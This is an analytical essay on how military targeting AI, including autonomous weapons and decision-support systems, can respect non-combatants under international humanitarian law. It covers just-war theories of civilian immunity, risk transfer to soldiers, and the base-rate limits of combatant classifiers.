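# Non-combatants and military AI: what machines can be built to respect, and what designers owe

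## The law, the ethics and the machines in question

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack them without further human approval. Non-combatants, the people whom parties to a war may not attack, have the most to lose from a mistake and no say in how the machines work. They include civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, medical and religious personnel, and fighters who are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). Whether a machine can take non-combatants into account is partly a legal question and partly a philosophical one, and it also depends on machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral considerations into software.

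### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but customary law still binds them. In an article on autonomous weapons, Zając (2023) finds that the customary rule on proportionality is practically identical in wording to the treaty's.

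Under the rule of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Using such a weapon breaks the rule however careful the soldier is.

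Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may still strike a lawful target knowing that some civilians nearby will probably die. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) limits this by forbidding an attack when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no figure or formula for deciding what is excessive.

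The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the treaty also mean that an attack must be judged by the situation before it took place. Zając explains that this holds even if the commander's information later proves wrong or incomplete. A strike can therefore be unlawful even if it kills nobody, or lawful even if it kills many. This makes it harder to test whether a machine complies with the law, because testers need to know what harm and what advantage it was reasonable to expect at the time, as well as how many people died.

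Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations and sets out precautions for attacks. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must pick the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage, and they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

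The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has an international mandate to work for the faithful application of international humanitarian law, holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. A UN expert group affirmed in September 2026 that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The legal question about a machine is therefore whether the people who use it can still meet their own duties. The duty to call off an attack can be hard to meet because someone has to notice the reason for doing so, and if a weapon picks its target hours after launch, there may be nobody watching.

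### Who counts as a non-combatant

Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a *levée en masse* (inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader). If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. Medical personnel and chaplains may belong to the armed forces, but Article 43 does not class them as combatants.

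The definition is harder to apply in civil wars, since many of the fighters belong to no state's army. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes that only people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting count as members of an armed group, and that everyone else is a civilian. The guidance is influential, but it is the ICRC's own reading of the law, which is not binding unless a competent court or the states acting together make it so.

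A civilian can lose protection. Under Article 51(3) civilians have it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Protocols define. The ICRC fills the gap with three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

- The act is likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that have protection from direct attack.
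- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The specific purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

A villager who buries a mine under a road that army convoys use meets all three. A baker who sells bread to the army's enemies does not, because the bread contributes only indirectly to any harm. The villager is open to attack while he prepares the act, travels to the road, lays the mine and travels back. His protection then returns in full, although a court may still try him for what he did. On this reading, a farmer who fights now and then regains his protection after each act, but a farmer with a continuous combat function in an armed group, such as its regular bomb-layer, stays open to attack for as long as he keeps that function, even while he is asleep.

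Article 41 also protects fighters who are hors de combat. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. In each case he must abstain from any hostile act and must not try to escape. The article covers anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker who overlooks raised hands therefore has no excuse if a reasonable attacker would have seen them. A person's status can also change within seconds, which matters for software because a list of targets that was correct last week, or at launch, may be wrong at the moment of the strike.

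### Moral status, immunity, liability and double effect

Philosophers who write about war use a vocabulary that only partly overlaps with the law's. A being has moral status if its interests and claims count for its own sake, not only for its usefulness to others. The driver of an army truck has moral status, but the truck, which matters only for its usefulness, does not. People have moral status whichever side they are on, even if they are soldiers who are lawful targets.

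Immunity is a person's right not to be attacked. The ICRC uses the word for legal protection from direct attack, whereas philosophers usually mean a moral right that would exist even without a treaty. Liability is the loss of that right through one's own conduct or role, so attacking a liable person need not wrong him. Attacking an immune person wrongs him even if the attack shortens the war. On the traditional view, being a combatant on either side of any war is enough to make someone liable. Critics look instead to each person's responsibility for an unjust threat, which could leave some soldiers immune and some civilians liable.

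Double effect is the doctrine that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm. Suppose one pilot bombs a bridge to cut off an army's supplies, knowing that the blast will kill a family in the house beside it. Another pilot bombs the house to terrify the town, killing the same family. The doctrine condemns the second pilot outright but may excuse the first, provided that the deaths are neither his aim nor his means and that the good he can expect is weighty enough to justify them. The law similarly bans attacks on civilians outright but tolerates incidental harm to them within limits. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it depends on intention, and it is far from clear that a targeting program has any. The obvious alternative is to consider the intentions of the people who built and deployed it.

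### Three ways to put ethics into a machine

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral principles or judgement into a machine's decisions. Designers usually take one of three approaches or combine them.

Designers can write explicit rules. For example, a hospital's dispensing software may block a drug if the patient's record lists an allergy to it. Anyone can read such a rule and check it, but it helps only in situations its author foresaw, and only if the record is correct.

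They can give the machine a cost to minimise. The planning software of a driverless car may compare many possible paths and assign to each path *a* an expected cost

$$C(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)\, c_i$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability of outcome *i* if the car takes that path and $c_i$ is the cost that the designers have attached to the outcome: a very large one for hitting a pedestrian, a small one for arriving late. The car takes the path with the lowest total. The ethics of this method sits in the numbers $c_i$, and somebody has to choose them. The sum also permits trade-offs that a rule would forbid, because enough small savings can outweigh a small risk to a person unless the designers add a hard limit.

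Designers can instead let the machine learn from examples. A company that trains a chatbot may show people pairs of replies, ask which is more acceptable, and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. Designers can use this method even when nobody can state the principle behind the preferences. But they can't simply read that principle off the trained model, and it is hard to foresee how the model will behave in cases unlike the examples.

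### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition and includes weapons whose operators can override them. The ICRC (2026) also uses a very similar definition. The UN expert group that discusses these weapons provisionally agreed, in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, that a system can still fit its description of a lethal autonomous weapon when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. A remotely operated drone, as Anews notes, may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator, in which case it is not an autonomous weapon.

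This definition is broad. Lundgren and Wood object that it includes landmines, missile interceptors and arguably even a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Narrow definitions also have problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for discussing non-combatants, because their exposure depends on whether anyone checks the target before the strike, and that check can be missing as easily with a simple machine as with a sophisticated one.

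After launch, such a weapon strikes when its sensor data fit a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2021). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then, looking no different, returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An ICRC official told reporters in August 2026 that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield, though Al-Monitor (2026) adds that experts know of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon directly targeted people.

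A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or plans, and a person decides. Such software can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They divide targeting into four phases: commanders set the goals, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and someone assesses the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, whereas decision-support systems can influence several. Reports describe the use of decision-support systems in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) calls them fully integrated into contemporary armed conflicts.

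Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how an error reaches its victim. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack can follow at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun point out, harm follows only when a human acts on it. That person is a safeguard if they have the time, information and inclination to disagree, but they may have none of these. People tend to trust computer output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, and an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen adds very little judgement of their own. In practice, then, the difference between the two kinds of system can be small. A civilian's life may depend on the same classification in both cases, so the question about non-combatants arises for both, even though the treaty talks that states extended in November 2026 for another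 two years deal with autonomous weapons.

### From a person in view to a decision

Zając divides a judgement of proportionality into three parts: estimating the incidental harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do these separately, and that software could do the first. With distinction placed before them and precautions running through to the end, the law yields a sequence of four steps. A system that takes a civilian into account must pass through all of them, or hand some of them to a person who will:

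1. Classify: decide whether the person or object in view is a lawful target or has protection.
2. Estimate: forecast which civilians an attack on a lawful target would kill or injure, and what civilian property it would damage.
3. Weigh: set that forecast against the military advantage and decide whether the harm would be excessive.
4. Restrain: hold fire, change the means of attack, or break off an attack already under way, if an earlier step rules it out or the situation changes.

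## What the moral status of non-combatants demands of a decision procedure

A machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets applies a legal distinction. The law does not include a reason for drawing the distinction where it does, and philosophers disagree about what the reason is. Their disagreement matters to a designer because each theory of immunity depends on different facts about a person, and a machine can act only on facts that its sensors or operators supply.

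### Why civilians are immune

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave the traditional view its modern form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar, 2010) summarises Walzer's account as the claim that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers on both sides threaten each other, whoever started the war, and civilians threaten nobody. In practice, whether someone is a legitimate target depends on whether they belong to the armed forces. McMahan (2010) points out in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that, on Walzer's view, an officer who will play no part in a particular war is still a legitimate target, while an academic who helps the government plan its strategy is not.

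This theory is the most convenient for a designer because the machine needs only one variable with two values, and uniforms and weapons are at least sometimes visible. The main objection is that outside war, people do not lose their rights just by posing a threat. A woman who fights back against a murderer threatens his life, yet he gains no right to kill her in self-defence. McMahan sees no reason why war should be different. If he is right, soldiers who resist an invasion have forfeited no rights.

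McMahan's account in *Killing in War* (2009) makes liability depend on moral responsibility for an objectively unjustified threat, even one that another person carries out. Lazar illustrates this with a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he plans to attack his former boss. She is not to blame, but she voluntarily took part in a trade she knew was risky, and on McMahan's theory even this minimal responsibility can make her liable. In war, the theory holds soldiers liable if they fight for an unjust cause but not if they fight for a just one, and it holds very few civilians liable to intentional attack.

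Lazar objects that McMahan cannot set a threshold for liability that covers nearly every soldier on the unjust side and still spares civilians. A threshold low enough to cover those soldiers also makes a great many civilians liable, since almost everyone in a modern state contributes something to what the government can do, and this leads to total war. If McMahan raises the threshold enough to spare those civilians, many soldiers are not liable either. No army could then fight without deliberately killing people who have kept their rights, which leads to pacifism in practice.

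Applying the theory also requires information that nobody on a battlefield has. According to Lazar, a soldier would need to know each adversary's personal history, the circumstances in which he decided to fight, his connection to a particular threat, his capacity for responsible choice, his beliefs and his intentions. The soldier would also have to know that his own cause is just. A targeting system would know little more than the soldier does. Surveillance records might supply some of the personal history, but no sensor can establish whether a war is just.

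McMahan does not want anyone to apply his theory in the field. He argues that the law should keep an exceptionless ban on intentional attacks on non-combatants, because people who fight unjust wars almost always believe their cause is just and would use any exception. A machine programmed with exceptions would apply them according to its owners' belief that their cause is just. So a designer has reason to encode the simple rule that protects people because they are non-combatants, even if McMahan is right about the underlying morality.

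In *Sparing Civilians* (2015) Lazar takes another route. He accepts that many soldiers keep their right not to be killed, and argues that killing non-combatants is still worse than killing combatants, with rare exceptions. Parry (2020), in *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, sets out his five arguments:

- Killing civilians is more likely to achieve nothing. Lazar himself finds the evidence for this mixed.
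- It is more often opportunistic, meaning that the killer uses the victim to bring something about, whereas killing a soldier usually removes an obstacle as well.
- Civilians are on average less likely than soldiers to be liable.
- Civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves.
- Soldiers weaken their own claim not to be killed, for instance by exposing themselves to risk in order to draw fire away from civilians.

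The argument about likelihood bears most directly on machines. Lazar (2015) holds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. If he is right, a confidence threshold (how probable it must be that a target is lawful before a system may attack) both reduces the number of mistakes and affects how gravely each one wrongs its victim.

Parry doubts this. Suppose B and D are both innocent, but one gunman's evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that B is liable, while another's makes it only 20 per cent likely that D is. A bystander knows that both are innocent and can save only one. On Lazar's principle she has stronger reason to save D, but Parry thinks she should toss a coin. Lazar could reply that a killer's evidence affects only what the killer ought to do. Parry answers that the principle would then give less support to laws that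 protect civilians, because a legislator is a third party. A designer who sets a threshold months before anyone fires looks rather like a legislator. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, goes further. He thinks Lazar's general claim is false and suggests a narrower one that covers only intentional killing by people with just aims.

Under any of these theories, a designer can follow the same rule for deliberate attacks: do not aim at non-combatants. The theories disagree about incidental deaths. Walzer allows either side to cause them within limits. McMahan allows only the just side to do so, because an unjust aim has no value to weigh against an innocent death, so even a flawless proportionality calculation would not justify the unjust side's strike. He adds that even a permissible killing of this kind overrides a right that the victim has not forfeited.

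### Prohibition, cost and claim

Designers can represent a civilian in at least three ways: as a prohibition, a cost or a claim. A prohibition is a test that a plan passes or fails. A cost is one term in a sum that the machine minimises, as in the driverless car's planning software. A claim is a separate entry for each person, recording what the plan would do to them and what reason anyone could give them for it.

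The claim comes closest to what philosophers mean by a right. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) quotes with approval Walzer's statement that the rights of people in war "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden". Walzer was writing about leaders who break the laws of war in an emergency and must carry the guilt, but the thought extends to any incidental death. A prohibition has no further role once a plan complies with it, and neither does a cost once it has been added to the total. But if a claim still stands after the strike, somebody owes the dead person's family at least an explanation.

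A militia commander is hiding in a town, and an attacker has two plans to kill him. In the first, the attacker shells a farmhouse to kill the commander's two brothers, both civilians, so that he will come out for the funeral, where a sniper will be waiting. In the second, a missile hits his car as it passes a bus stop, and the blast kills two civilians in the queue. The plans are equally likely to succeed. If a machine assigns each civilian death a penalty of *c* and minimises the total penalty, it ranks the plans equally, because each totals 2*c*.

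A prohibition on using civilian deaths as a means separates the plans only if the software represents why each plan works. One way to check is to remove the civilians from the model and run the plan again. The missile still kills the commander if nobody is at the bus stop, but if nobody is in the farmhouse there is no funeral, so that plan fails. Nobody has to decide whether a program has intentions to use this check. It could also catch a plan that no programmer intended, for example one that a learning system found because past strikes on relatives' houses tended to bring fighters into the open.

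Designers could instead keep the cost function but give a death that serves as a means a greater weight, *kc* rather than *c*. The machine would then choose the missile. However, it would still kill the brothers if the alternative killed more than 2*k* people as a side effect, so with *k* = 10 it would choose the farmhouse over a blast that killed 21. That result is right according to some moral theories, but anyone who thinks the ban on attacking civilians is absolute needs a rule that applies however many people the alternative would kill.

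The prohibition on using deaths as a means also has a gap, since it does not rank the plans it permits. Suppose a third plan is to wait an hour until the car reaches open country, where the strike kills no civilians. The prohibition alone permits both this plan and the strike at the bus stop. A cost function correctly ranks waiting above striking at the bus stop. So does a record of claims, since the two people in the queue could object that the attacker needed only to wait.

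The second example concerns how risk is spread. One plan exposes one civilian to a 0.9 probability of death. Another exposes 1,000 civilians to a probability of 0.0009 each. Expected deaths are the same:

$$1 \times 0.9 \;=\; 1{,}000 \times 0.0009 \;=\; 0.9$$

A machine that minimises expected deaths again ranks the two plans equally, at 0.9 deaths each, although their risks differ. If the thousand risks in the second plan are independent, the chance that somebody dies is $1 - 0.9991^{1000}$, or about 59 per cent, against 90 per cent in the first plan. But the second plan also carries a chance of about 23 per cent that two or more people die, which cannot happen when only one is exposed. If a single stray bomb would either kill the whole crowd or miss it entirely, the risks are not independent, and the second plan carries a 0.09 per cent chance of killing a thousand people.

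A ban on aiming at civilians doesn't help choose between the two plans, since nobody in either plan is a target. Designers could add a limit on any one person's risk of death, say 0.5, which would rule out the first plan and allow the second. But it would also allow a plan that exposed a million people to a risk of 0.0009 each, with 900 expected deaths.

A machine that keeps claims separate compares people one at a time. In its simplest form it picks the plan *a* for which the worst-placed person's risk is lowest:

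$$\min_a \; \max_i \; p_i(a)$$

where $p_i(a)$ is person *i*'s probability of death under plan *a*. It chooses the crowd, because the lone civilian's complaint is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's. This captures something that the sum loses: it is hard to justify to one person that she should bear nearly all the danger. But the formula is also blind to numbers, and would choose the crowd of a million just as readily. It also takes no account of what happens later. If someone in the crowd dies, her death is as complete as the lone civilian's would have been, and her family may not care that her risk was small beforehand.

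McMahan gives a case in which a record of claims does better than a cost function or a prohibition. A government holds a hundred innocent civilians and will kill fifty of them at random. An intervening force can prevent this with either of two attacks. One will kill five of the hundred as a side effect, and the other will kill five neutral bystanders. Both attacks kill five innocent people and neither aims at them, so neither a cost function nor a prohibition can choose between them. McMahan thinks that the force should choose the attack that endangers the captives, because it raises each captive's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent. The attacker can cite that improvement when explaining the risk to each captive, but can cite no such benefit to a neutral bystander. To reach this answer, a machine has to record each person's risk if nobody attacks, as well as the risk under each plan.

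Most civilians who live near an enemy target are bystanders, since the attack does not make them safer. McMahan thinks that only necessity can justify harming them, and then only if the harm prevented significantly exceeds the harm caused. So considering each person's claim separately is not enough to decide whether an attack is justified. A decision procedure that respected civilians would need a prohibition on using them as a means, a count of expected deaths, and a record of who bears the risk and what each person gains. Somebody would still have to decide how much military advantage justifies the loss of a life, and some critics deny that a machine's calculation can ever be an adequate response to a person's moral claim.

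### How much risk soldiers owe to civilians

The distinction between means and side effects leaves a loophole. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) describes how a soldier who knows that his shell will hit a family could avoid blame by concentrating on the gun position next door and firing exactly as he would have anyway. Walzer closes the loophole by requiring due care, or "double intention". Attackers must aim only at the military target and also try to limit harm to civilians, accepting risk to themselves.

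Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars in France by throwing in grenades. Richards feared civilians might be sheltering there, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans inside could then come out shooting. Walzer thinks the warning was what we expect of soldiers, rather than heroism.

Luban puts invented numbers on the case. Say that a warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury if there are Germans in the cellar, that silence carries no risk for him, and that civilians survive if he shouts and die or suffer injury if he doesn't. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting costs Richards a 5 per cent risk. Silence costs any civilian inside a 100 per cent risk. Luban calls the relation between such figures the risk transfer ratio:

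$$R = \frac{\text{extra risk to civilians from the tactic that is safer for soldiers}}{\text{risk that soldiers avoid by choosing it}}$$

Here *R* is 20. (For a cellar chosen at random it would be 18, because one in ten holds no civilians, but the argument is the same.) Luban argues that if lives have equal worth, soldiers may not choose a tactic with an *R* above one, and the honour of their profession may require them to accept danger even when *R* is below one. He adds that the size of the soldier's own risk matters too, since running a 5 per cent risk may be a duty but running a 50 per cent risk is heroic.

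In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, wrote instead that a combatant is "a citizen in uniform" and that the state needs a compelling reason to endanger his life. On Luban's reading, they rank the safety of civilians under the state's effective control above that of its soldiers, and the safety of its soldiers above that of enemy civilians outside its control.

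Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 with four cases. In each, Hezbollah fighters have seized an Israeli kibbutz, and the army has to take it back. The civilians inside may be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer hold that the soldiers must run the same risks in every case, because the civilians' identity makes no difference to what the soldiers may do to them.

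The New York Review of Books printed the next exchange that June. Kasher and Yadlin denied that they put soldiers ahead of foreign civilians, and said that the kibbutz was under Israeli control in any case. They accepted Walzer's principle that attackers must bear costs, but argued that a cost need not be a danger. In its Gaza operation of 2008–2009, the Israeli army had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to attack. They also argued that warnings are not enough, because some people always stay behind: the old, the sick, their carers, and people with nowhere to go. Someone has to check whether anyone is still there, and that usually puts soldiers in danger. Walzer (2016) summed up his opponents' position as requiring exactly zero additional risk.

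McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but thinks both sides argue badly for their positions. A state's duty to protect its soldiers cannot permit them to harm others, just as a mother who tells her son to stay safe on a dangerous errand does not permit him to injure passers-by. McMahan thinks soldiers owe civilians special care because taking risks is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters, and because the choice is usually between killing a civilian and letting a soldier die. He rejects Margalit and Walzer's suggestion that soldiers owe this care because they have been trained to injure people. He makes an exception where a just cause depends on keeping the soldiers alive, so that protecting them will mean fewer wrongful killings in the end.

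Luban's reply to Kasher and Yadlin seems to settle the question of nationality. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy's violence, but they have a duty to protect everybody from the violence they themselves use, just as a driver must be as careful abroad as at home. A targeting program that gave foreign civilians less weight would therefore be wrongly designed. How much danger soldiers must accept is far less settled. Neither Luban nor Margalit and Walzer give a figure, and the law requires "feasible" precautions without specifying how much risk is feasible.

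### A robot with no life to lose

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who designed software to keep armed robots within the laws of war, thinks that a machine can escape this dilemma. Arkin and his colleagues write that robots "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence", because robots need not use force in self-defence. They say an ethical robot would have to be like this, but they do not promise that armies will build robots that way. They would still allow such a robot to cause incidental deaths and to defend human soldiers under attack.

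The claim is convincing for a cheap robot working alone. If one were sent to Richards's cellar door, neither of Luban's limits would apply, because there would be no human risk on the other side of the ratio and a 50 per cent chance of destruction is acceptable for a machine. An army that could send such a robot but shells the house from a distance instead also loses the excuse that it was sparing its soldiers.

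Arkin's claim is harder to satisfy when the robot is expensive. Suppose its designers value it at one hundredth of a civilian life, and shouting a warning carries a 50 per cent chance of losing it. The expected loss from warning is then equivalent to 0.005 lives. If the robot estimates a 0.4 per cent chance that a single civilian is in the cellar, the expected loss from silence is 0.004 lives, so it throws the grenade without warning. If the robot is given any positive value, there is some probability of civilian presence below which it protects itself. Only a value of zero strictly satisfies Arkin's claim, and a force that used it would lose robots even where civilians were very unlikely to be present.

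Luban's discussion of soldiers as military "assets" suggests how to weigh the loss of a robot against harm to civilians. He rejects the argument that a soldier's life should count for more than a civilian's because the mission needs him, since this counts the soldier twice. The soldier is worth as much as anyone else as a person, while as an asset he is a means that the army may order to die for the mission. A robot is only an asset, so its price gives it no claim against a civilian, and its loss should count only for its effect on the attack or on other people. Luban notes that, under the law, a military advantage does not qualify if it is barely perceptible or far in the future. Preserving the only mine-clearing robot on a road that an ambulance column needs tonight might therefore qualify, but a general wish to save the procurement budget would not.

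Arkin's claim is harder to sustain when the robot guards soldiers. Suppose a robot is leading a patrol when a figure approaches in the dark. Waiting to identify the figure carries a 10 per cent chance that the robot is destroyed, and losing the robot raises each soldier's risk of death by 20 percentage points, so waiting adds 2 points to each soldier's risk. If firing at once carries a 40 per cent chance of killing a civilian, Luban's ratio for any one soldier is 20, the same as at the cellar door, and the robot should wait. The answer is less clear if the figure is more likely to be an attacker or the patrol is larger. The robot still has no life to protect, but its designers must decide how much danger the soldiers should accept for the sake of a stranger, the question on which Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Margalit and Walzer.

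## Telling combatants from civilians

The robot leading the patrol had to estimate how likely it was that the figure in the dark was a civilian. Such an estimate comes from a classifier, a program that takes in data about a person or object, from a camera or from records such as phone logs, and returns a label, usually with a score for how well the label fits. For an engineer, distinction is a sorting problem. A classifier can solve it only if its labels match the law's categories and its data contain enough information to tell those categories apart.

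### What goes in and what comes out

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a submarine officer whose periscope camera shows an unfamiliar boat. One neural network finds vessels in the image, and another scores them against the 20 most common classes in a reference database of warships. The boat is a whaler. Its highest scores are 28 per cent for a training ship, which the paper treats as a fairly civilian class, and 20 per cent for a patrol boat. A map of the parts of the image that affected the scores shows that the harpoon raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one. The officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the way.

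This picture was chosen to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a classifier can only return labels from its list, however odd the object. The paper supposes that the training data contained no whalers.

In another of their examples, an aircraft watches the countryside around a military camp. People look so small from that height that the software detects them by their movement and guesses what they are mainly from their size. It reports a group of people approaching the camp and scores what they might be doing, giving playing and running similar scores and digging a slightly lower one. Cameras on the ground then show that they are children playing. If the aerial image was too coarse to show this, better software could not have worked it out from that image alone.

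The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that face recognition systems can identify a person but not that person's legal status, so even a correct match leaves open whether the person may be attacked. The institute also cites whistleblowers who said that biometric systems in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests.

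### Surrender, wounds and part-time fighters

Civilian status depends on what people do, what they intend and what is happening around them, so it cannot be seen directly. The same is true of the protected status of fighters who are hors de combat.

Whether a fighter is surrendering depends on his intention, and a camera can record only his posture. A man with his arms up may be surrendering, waving to friends or lifting a child over a wall. Sparrow (*Twenty seconds to comply*, 2015) expects robots to have difficulty recognizing surrender because they can't easily build an accurate model of the world from their sensors, and because the signals depend on context. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, raised the same worry during the UN talks of November 2026, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. Soldiers misread surrenders too, so these difficulties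 are a reason to expect errors from machines but do not show that machines must do worse than soldiers.

Software also has trouble judging whether someone is wounded. A heat-sensing camera may show a man lying still beside a rifle. He could be dying, asleep or waiting to shoot, and he is hors de combat only if he is dying. Watching him for another minute might show which it is, if the weapon can delay its attack that long.

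Part-time fighters cause a different problem, because a villager who lays a mine has the same face, house and phone before and after he does it. A database that lists him as a fighter on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday unless it records why and when he lost his protection. On the ICRC's reading, the label should lapse after a single act but remain if he has a continuous combat function. A score for "links to an armed group" does not distinguish between the two cases.

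Lawyers can also disagree when they know every fact. Saito and Godsoe (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, consider a civilian who launches a team of AI agents in a cyberattack and then leaves them to run on their own. The ICRC's test requires the harm to follow from his act in one causal step, but here it follows from decisions the agents made after he left. Saito and Godsoe argue that the rule on acts integral to a larger operation doesn't help, because it presupposes other human participants whose conduct lawyers can classify separately. Until lawyers agree on how to classify this man, designers have no correct label to train a classifier on.

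### Can a programmer define a civilian?

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey thinks that attempts to program a machine to tell combatants from civilians fail at the start. A computer needs a procedure written out in full detail, like a knitting pattern, and Sharkey argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that we have no adequate definition of a civilian to translate into code. He also doubts that the sensors are good enough, since British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

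Sharkey's objection is strongest against explicit rules. Article 50 defines civilians by what they are not, so a programmer who tries to encode it has to define still more terms. A system that learns from examples doesn't need a written definition, but somebody has to label the examples and decide whether, say, an armed group's tax collector counts as a fighter. The labels then supply the definition that Sharkey finds missing, but it is harder to inspect in training data than in a written rule.

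The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argue that where some of the people present are not combatants, telling who is a combatant often requires working out what people intend. The ICRC's criterion of specific purpose supports them. A man digging beside a road may be planting a mine or clearing a drain. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) adds that robots cannot identify with human beings as other people can, and that identifying with others makes people more reluctant to kill. But reluctance to kill is different from accuracy in telling who is a combatant. A program without any fellow feeling might predict what the digger will do next from how others have behaved in similar places, though it would have few relevant examples in a new situation.

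Engineers can reply that much of war needs no such judgement, because many military objects have stable signatures. An air-defence radar, for example, sends out recognisable pulses, and civilians rarely own one. Sparrow, despite his doubts about surrender, accepts that there may be only military objects to find in submarine warfare or attacks on air defences. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects the objections based on distinction. The wording of Article 48 helps this side, since it puts the duty to distinguish on "the Parties to the conflict". If a machine cannot recognise civilians, a commander might meet that duty by sending it only to places where there are none.

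The reply is convincing for radars and submarines. But a signature identifies equipment, not the condition of the people near it, and a tank can still match its signature while its crew climbs out with their hands up. Buildings are harder still, because their legal status depends on how they are used, and many lives can be at stake. The US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed at least 157 people, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

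### Why most of the people a good classifier flags may be civilians

Signatures help least in towns and villages, where a few fighters live among many civilians. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are combatants. A classifier that flags 90 per cent of combatants and 5 per cent of civilians would flag 18 combatants and 49 civilians.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
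| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged person is a combatant is

$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.90 \times 20}{0.90 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{18}{67} \approx 0.27$$

About 73 per cent of the people the program flags are civilians, because the base rate (the share of combatants in the population) is low. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to one, so the program flags more civilians than combatants even though its error rate among civilians is low and its success rate among combatants is high. If half of the adults were combatants, the same program would flag 450 combatants and 25 civilians, and only about 5 per cent of the people it flagged would be civilians.

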